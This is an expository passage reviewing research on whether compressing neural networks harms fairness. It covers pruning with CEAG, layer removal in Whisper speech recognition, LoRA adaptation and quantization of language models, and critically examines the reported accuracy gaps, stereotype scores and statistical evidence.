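One possible remedy is to enforce the limits on images that the network does not train on. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting the data in two, using the first part to adjust the weights and the second to check the limits. They found, in theory and in experiments, that this made limits hold much better on new data. CEAG would need a small change to do this, with the program updating the multipliers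 from each group's accuracy on the second part.

Cherepanova and colleagues tried something similar on the X-rays, calculating the penalties on the validation images. The average difference between the sexes on the test images was between 0.054 and 0.091, no better than without a penalty. But their penalties also adjusted the weights, so the network could fit the validation images too. In the 2018 design, the weights learn only from the first part of the data.

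CEAG might still benefit less than the 2018 results suggest. A multiplier works by giving a group's training images more weight, but an image that the network already classifies with near certainty produces almost no gradient to multiply. The split would also leave fewer training photographs for small groups, which already have the fewest. Hashemizadeh and colleagues didn't test the split.

Fairness on training data sometimes carries over to new data. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposed requiring instead that rejected applicants from every group have the same chance of being accepted after a limited effort to improve. This requirement held about as well on test data as on training data, even in networks with more weights than they needed. Those networks made errors on roughly 12% to 13% of both sets, so they had not memorised their training data, which may be why the requirement carried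 over.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, derived upper bounds on how far fairness on new data can differ from fairness in training. The bounds use mutual information, which in this setting measures how much a trained model depends on the particular examples it was trained on. They are consistent with the pattern here, in which the training figures were most misleading for networks that had memorised their images, but Laakom and colleagues did not study pruned models.

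All the test images in the CEAG experiments came from the same collections as the training images, and a deployed model would face less familiar ones. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) suggests how much that can matter, though it used pruning for another purpose, to remove racial bias from language models. Deleting selected neurons brought the average bias close to zero when the test questions had the same context as those used to select the neurons. But deleting neurons selected on financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%.

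### The dense model as the standard

Even if CEAG's limits held perfectly on new data, they would preserve the dense model's inequalities. A sparse UTKFace model could recognise 28% of "Others" and 86% of white people and still meet a one-point limit. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found that the speech recogniser Whisper was also unequal before any pruning, getting 27.2% of words wrong for Black speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers.

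On FairFace, the best method depends on the fairness standard. The dense model was least accurate for Hispanic people, at 58.1% on test photographs. After pruning, accuracy for this group was 54.8% with equalized loss, 50.9% with plain fine-tuning and 50.3% with CEAG, while overall accuracy was about 65% in all three cases. Yet equalized loss had a pairwise disparity of 6.0 points, compared with 4.3 for CEAG. The measure counts a gap as a disparity even when a disadvantaged group loses less accuracy than the others. CEAG's measure suits someone who wants to know what pruning changed, but someone deciding which of these models to deploy might reasonably prefer the one trained with equalized loss.

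Hashemizadeh and colleagues reply that engineers can add limits for other kinds of fairness, and they warn that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. But an added limit would have the same problem with new data. Requiring the model to recognise at least half of every group, for example, would change nothing on UTKFace, because even the model with ordinary fine-tuning recognises 69.4% of the "Others" in its training photographs.

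### Which groups the experiments cover

According to the paper's abstract, CEAG scales to "hundreds of protected sub-groups". The largest experiment had 100 groups, which were image classes such as apples and bicycles. The largest number of groups of people was 14, formed by combining seven races and two genders in FairFace.

In 11 of the 15 combinations, an image's group determines the right answer, which makes extreme losses more likely, as with the Hispanic faces in the FairGRAPE study. A model that screens job applicants or reads X-rays predicts something other than the group. The closest match in these experiments is the four combinations that predict gender with races as groups. In those four, the largest excess gap after plain fine-tuning was at most 0.9 points on training images and 1.4 on test images, so CEAG had very little to correct. The blond-hair experiment by Hooker and colleagues,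 where the groups also differed from the answer, found a similar-sized difference between women and men.

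## Whether other ways of making models cheaper have the same hidden cost

In the ethics statement of the CEAG paper, Hashemizadeh and colleagues warn that pruning "can exacerbate systemic biases" even when engineers apply a remedy. No remedy they tried worked reliably on new data, so they advise anyone deploying a sparse model to consider the implications, and add that commercial use could have unintended consequences. They also decline to endorse using CEAG for facial recognition, although most of their experiments used photographs of faces.

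The six authors' warning covers only pruning. The paper mentions other ways of shrinking a model but doesn't test them. Farnadi and three colleagues later studied a method that makes training cheaper and did not find similar harm. Other researchers have tested speech recognisers and language models, and some of them found similar harm.

### Cheaper training with LoRA

Engineers who adapt a large model to a new task can adjust all its weights, which is called full fine-tuning. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and train a small correction instead. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the adapted table is

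W + AB

where A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, A and B hold 16,000 numbers between them, compared with a million in W. This saves memory and computation during training, but the finished model costs as much to run as before.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, suspected that LoRA might share pruning's side effect, because both limit how closely a model can fit unusual examples. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image models and two language models, in tasks that included detecting hate speech and judging age and gender from UTKFace photographs. LoRA sometimes did worse. For example, with the smaller image model, it was less accurate than full fine-tuning at judging the age of Black people, the group for which it performed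 worst. The gap disappeared with a stronger image model, and across all the tasks the team found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair. Changing the rank also made little difference, although a lower rank restricts the model more.

Sukumaran, Feizi and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, reached the same conclusion. Sukumaran and Farnadi had both worked on CEAG. The team adapted three image models, CLIP, DINO and ViT, to three datasets. Aircrafts has 100 types of aeroplane, GeoDE has 40 kinds of object photographed in six regions of the world, and Waterbirds has land birds and water birds against backgrounds that may not match their habitat. They also tried adding a penalty for unequal losses:

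minimise J(θ; D) + c × the sum over all groups of (J(θ; Dₐ) − the average of the groups' losses)²

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. Like equalized loss, the penalty does not account for how the groups compared before training. It is also the kind of fixed penalty that CEAG was meant to avoid. The team searched for a suitable c between 0.01 and 100 for every combination of model, dataset and method.

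The table gives the F1 score of the worst-served class, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model identifies with how often it is right when it predicts that class. A perfect score is 100.

| Dataset | Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE | CLIP | 88.3 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| GeoDE | DINO | 83.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
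| GeoDE | ViT | 87.0 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Waterbirds | CLIP | 67.4 | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| Waterbirds | DINO | 64.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Waterbirds | ViT | 77.9 | 82.1 | 80.5 |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning in four of the six cases, by up to 12 points, and trailed by at most about one point in the others. Its largest leads came with DINO, where it was also more accurate overall, so it may simply have trained better models there. The penalty made little difference, raising the worst class's score by at most 1.7 points and lowering it in two cases.

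These groups were objects and birds, so the results are weak evidence about people. Ding and colleagues tested groups of people, so their study is better evidence that LoRA has no general tendency to harm them. LoRA may differ from pruning here because it leaves all the original weights in place, including any that matter only to a small group.

### Speech recognition with fewer layers

Speech recognition provides the strongest example of a loss that an overall score would hide. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number spoken. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar pruned Whisper by removing whole layers, two at a time, instead of scattered weights. The shortened Whisper passed its output through a small connecting network to a language model, which wrote the transcript.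 After each cut, the team retrained the connecting network from scratch on 100 hours of English recordings.

They tested the systems on Fair-Speech, a collection of 26,417 recordings labelled with the speaker's ethnicity, gender, age and socioeconomic status. These are the word error rates for the largest version of Whisper, which has 32 layers:

| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap between Black and Asian speakers (points) | Black rate ÷ Asian rate |
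|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

After the two-layer cut, the error rate rose by a statistically significant amount for only one of seven ethnic groups, Black speakers, who already had the highest rate. Their excess loss was 1.4 points by the measure used in CEAG, with word errors in place of wrong answers. An engineer who looked only at the overall error rate would have accepted the cut as an improvement.

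The evidence for that particular rise is weak. The team trained each system only once, and a second run with a different random seed might not show the same 0.9-point increase. Their significance test resampled the recordings, so it doesn't account for random variation in training. The test gave a p-value of 0.009, which is above the threshold of about 0.007 set by a standard correction for testing seven groups.

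The gap grew with each deeper cut, which is harder to attribute to chance. But by then the overall error rate had also risen sharply, so the damage was no longer hidden. With the two smaller versions of Whisper, the first cut raised the overall rate by 10.8 and 2.3 points, enough for any engineer to notice.

The gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with men faring worse. The gap between age groups narrowed, but only because the oldest speakers, who had started with the highest error rate, lost accuracy more slowly than the rest.

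The team also tested the systems on Common Voice, another collection of recordings, and concluded that gaps between accents persisted there without clearly widening. For English, removing eight layers raised the error rate from 11.1% to 17.8% for speakers with American accents, and from 15.8% to 24.8% for those with Indian and other South Asian accents. The gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed, from 1.42 to 1.39. On Fair-Speech, the ratio between Black and Asian speakers also ended slightly lower than it began. The results on the two collections therefore look more alike than the team suggests. In both, the gap widened in percentage points but not as a ratio, and the main difference is that the overall error rate on Common Voice rose from the first cut.

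Kolluri and colleagues also added LoRA to the language model. Before any pruning, this reduced the overall error rate from 21.6% to 17.7% and helped every ethnic group. But it helped Asian speakers proportionally more than Black speakers, so the ratio of Black to Asian speakers' error rates rose from 1.99 to 2.20. The ratio was higher with LoRA at every level of pruning.

This result may not contradict the earlier LoRA studies, because they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, while Kolluri and colleagues compared it with leaving the language model unadapted. Kolluri and colleagues also trained the LoRA systems for twice as many passes through the English data. Their result shows that extra training can mostly benefit people whom a system already serves well, and full fine-tuning might have had the same effect.

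### Lower precision and factual accuracy

Engineers usually make language models cheaper to run by quantizing them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so the weights have to be rounded. Each bit removed roughly doubles the typical rounding error. The bound that Tran and colleagues derived for pruning depends on how far the weights move, so the same mathematics applies to rounding. Quantization might therefore also harm some groups more than others, though rounding usually moves the weights less than deleting most of them does.

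A compressed language model could harm a group by becoming less accurate for its members, as Whisper did, or by writing more stereotypes about them. Either can happen without the other. CEAG measures only loss of accuracy, while most studies of compressed language models measure stereotypes.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) examined both accuracy and stereotypes, but its accuracy tests compared facts about well-known and obscure subjects rather than groups of people. The study applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion weights. Even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The compressed models' median confidence in these new errors was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

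When the team removed 5% of one model's layers, the model lost 19% of the obscure PopQA facts it had known and 38% to 40% of the more familiar ones. The early image studies would suggest the reverse, that rare facts disappear first. The model had known few obscure facts, and some of those may have been easy to guess. The pattern was also less consistent on a second set of questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever is rare in the training data is always affected most.

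### Stereotypes in compressed language models

Wu and colleagues also used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links "he" and "she" to jobs according to gender stereotypes. After one method of 3-bit quantization, a Llama model's preference for the stereotyped answer rose by about six percentage points in examples about men and fell by about four in examples about women. The overall change was close to zero. They argue that an overall bias score therefore can't show that a compressed model is fair.

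Their most extreme examples are less reliable. In one pruned model, the preference for stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 74. Among many small groups, some will show large changes by chance.

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues tested quantization alone more broadly. They ran four models on 13 benchmarks, using three quantization methods at seven settings in total. The table shows some of their results for AWQ, a method designed to protect the weights that most influence the model's output. The knowledge test is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The stereotype test is BBQ, with questions that can't be answered from the text. A higher BBQ score means the model relies on stereotypes more often.

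| Model | Test | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Knowledge | 63.1 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 42.6 |
| | Stereotypes | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion weights | Knowledge | 79.7 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| | Stereotypes | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

At 4 bits, the Llama model did slightly better on the knowledge test while its stereotype score nearly doubled, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the change. At 3 bits, its stereotype score more than tripled, but it also lost about a third of its accuracy on the knowledge test. The Qwen model's stereotype score barely changed at any precision.

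Stronger quantization also made most of the models less likely to produce toxic text when prompted to. At 3 bits, the share of toxic answers fell from 88.9% to 52.4% for Llama and from 56.5% to 19.4% for Qwen. But strongly quantized models also became worse at following instructions and gave fewer useful answers, so the drop in toxicity is not purely an improvement.

Some of the evidence on unfair decisions is erratic. In a test with only 200 prompts, the models predicted people's incomes, and the team measured the gap between men and women in how often they received a favourable prediction. Llama's gap was 6.1 points before quantization. A method called GPTQ reduced it to 0.2 at 4 bits but increased it to 13.8 at 8 bits. Since 8-bit rounding changes the weights much less, these swings probably reflect an unreliable test more than a real effect of quantization.

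### Why the studies disagree

Many of the results conflict because studies measure bias differently. Some tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and to its opposite, while others examine what the model writes. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that strong quantization often made models look less biased on the probability tests and more biased in their written answers. The quantized models had become less certain about both kinds of sentence, which made their preferences look more balanced.

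Different measures probably also explain why two studies got conflicting results on WinoBias. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization usually changed the accuracy gap between examples about men and women by less than three points. Wu and colleagues found larger shifts in opposite directions, but they measured how often a model preferred the stereotype. Some of their largest shifts also came from methods that Marcuzzi's team did not test, including removing layers.

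The strength of compression matters too, and a model's label can be inaccurate about it. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files of several quantized models and found that a "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" version averaged 2.8. Two studies of "2-bit" models may therefore be testing quite different amounts of rounding.

Ferrara's main finding is that standard checks can miss stereotypes in longer answers. At every level of quantization, the Qwen model refused about 98% of harmful requests and gave the unbiased answer to about 97% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. But an independent AI judge found a stereotype in 23.8% of the 4-bit version's answers to open-ended questions in eight languages, compared with 26.7% for the 2-bit version and 26.6% for a 1-bit version.

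Those figures show that the model often produced stereotypes, but not that quantization caused them. The figures barely rise as precision falls, and the first comes from a model that had already been compressed. According to a smaller judge from the same family as the model, the rate rose steadily from 4.2% to 7.8%, but that judge's ratings did not correlate with those of two independent judges. Ferrara treats the increase as provisional, although the paper's abstract calls increased bias the "principal side effect" of quantization.

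A second test in the same paper is better evidence of an increase in bias. On about 960 prompts at each level, the independent judge found biased text in 13.5% of the answers at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts, and the 2-bit model did about as well as the 4-bit one on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But the test covered only one model, and an AI judge decided what counted as biased.

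Ferrara suggests why refusals might survive while other behaviour changes. A language model chooses each word by comparing scores, and rounding adds noise to them. If the score for a refusal leads by ten times the typical noise, doubling the noise still reverses fewer than one choice in a million. If an unbiased continuation leads by only the typical noise, it loses about 16% of the time, and doubling the noise raises that to 31%. Training teaches models directly to refuse harmful requests, so Ferrara expects wide leads for refusals and narrow ones for continuations that avoid stereotypes in ordinary writing.

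This resembles the account of pruning in which groups near a decision boundary lose the most accuracy. Eugenia Iofinova's 2026 thesis, *On the utility and effects of efficiency in artificial neural networks*, similarly attributes much of the added bias in heavily pruned image models to greater uncertainty in marginal cases. Ferrara claims only that the explanation is consistent with the results.

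### Remedies built into compression

Researchers have also tried to reduce bias during compression. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) changes how the GPTQ method rounds a language model's weights, so that the quantized model favours stereotyped text less. Debias-SparseGPT modifies pruning with a similar aim.

These methods try to reduce stereotypes in a model's output, whatever the original model was like, while CEAG limits how far any group's loss of accuracy can exceed the average loss. A model could write fewer stereotypes about Black people and still misunderstand more of what they say. CEAG can't be applied directly to open-ended writing, because there is often no single right answer from which to calculate accuracy.

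CEAG's limit, applied to word error rates instead of accuracy, would suit speech recognition better. With a tolerance of one point, the two-layer cut to Whisper would have failed, because Black speakers' excess loss was 1.4 points even though the overall error rate improved. Engineers could run this check on new recordings without using CEAG to train the model.
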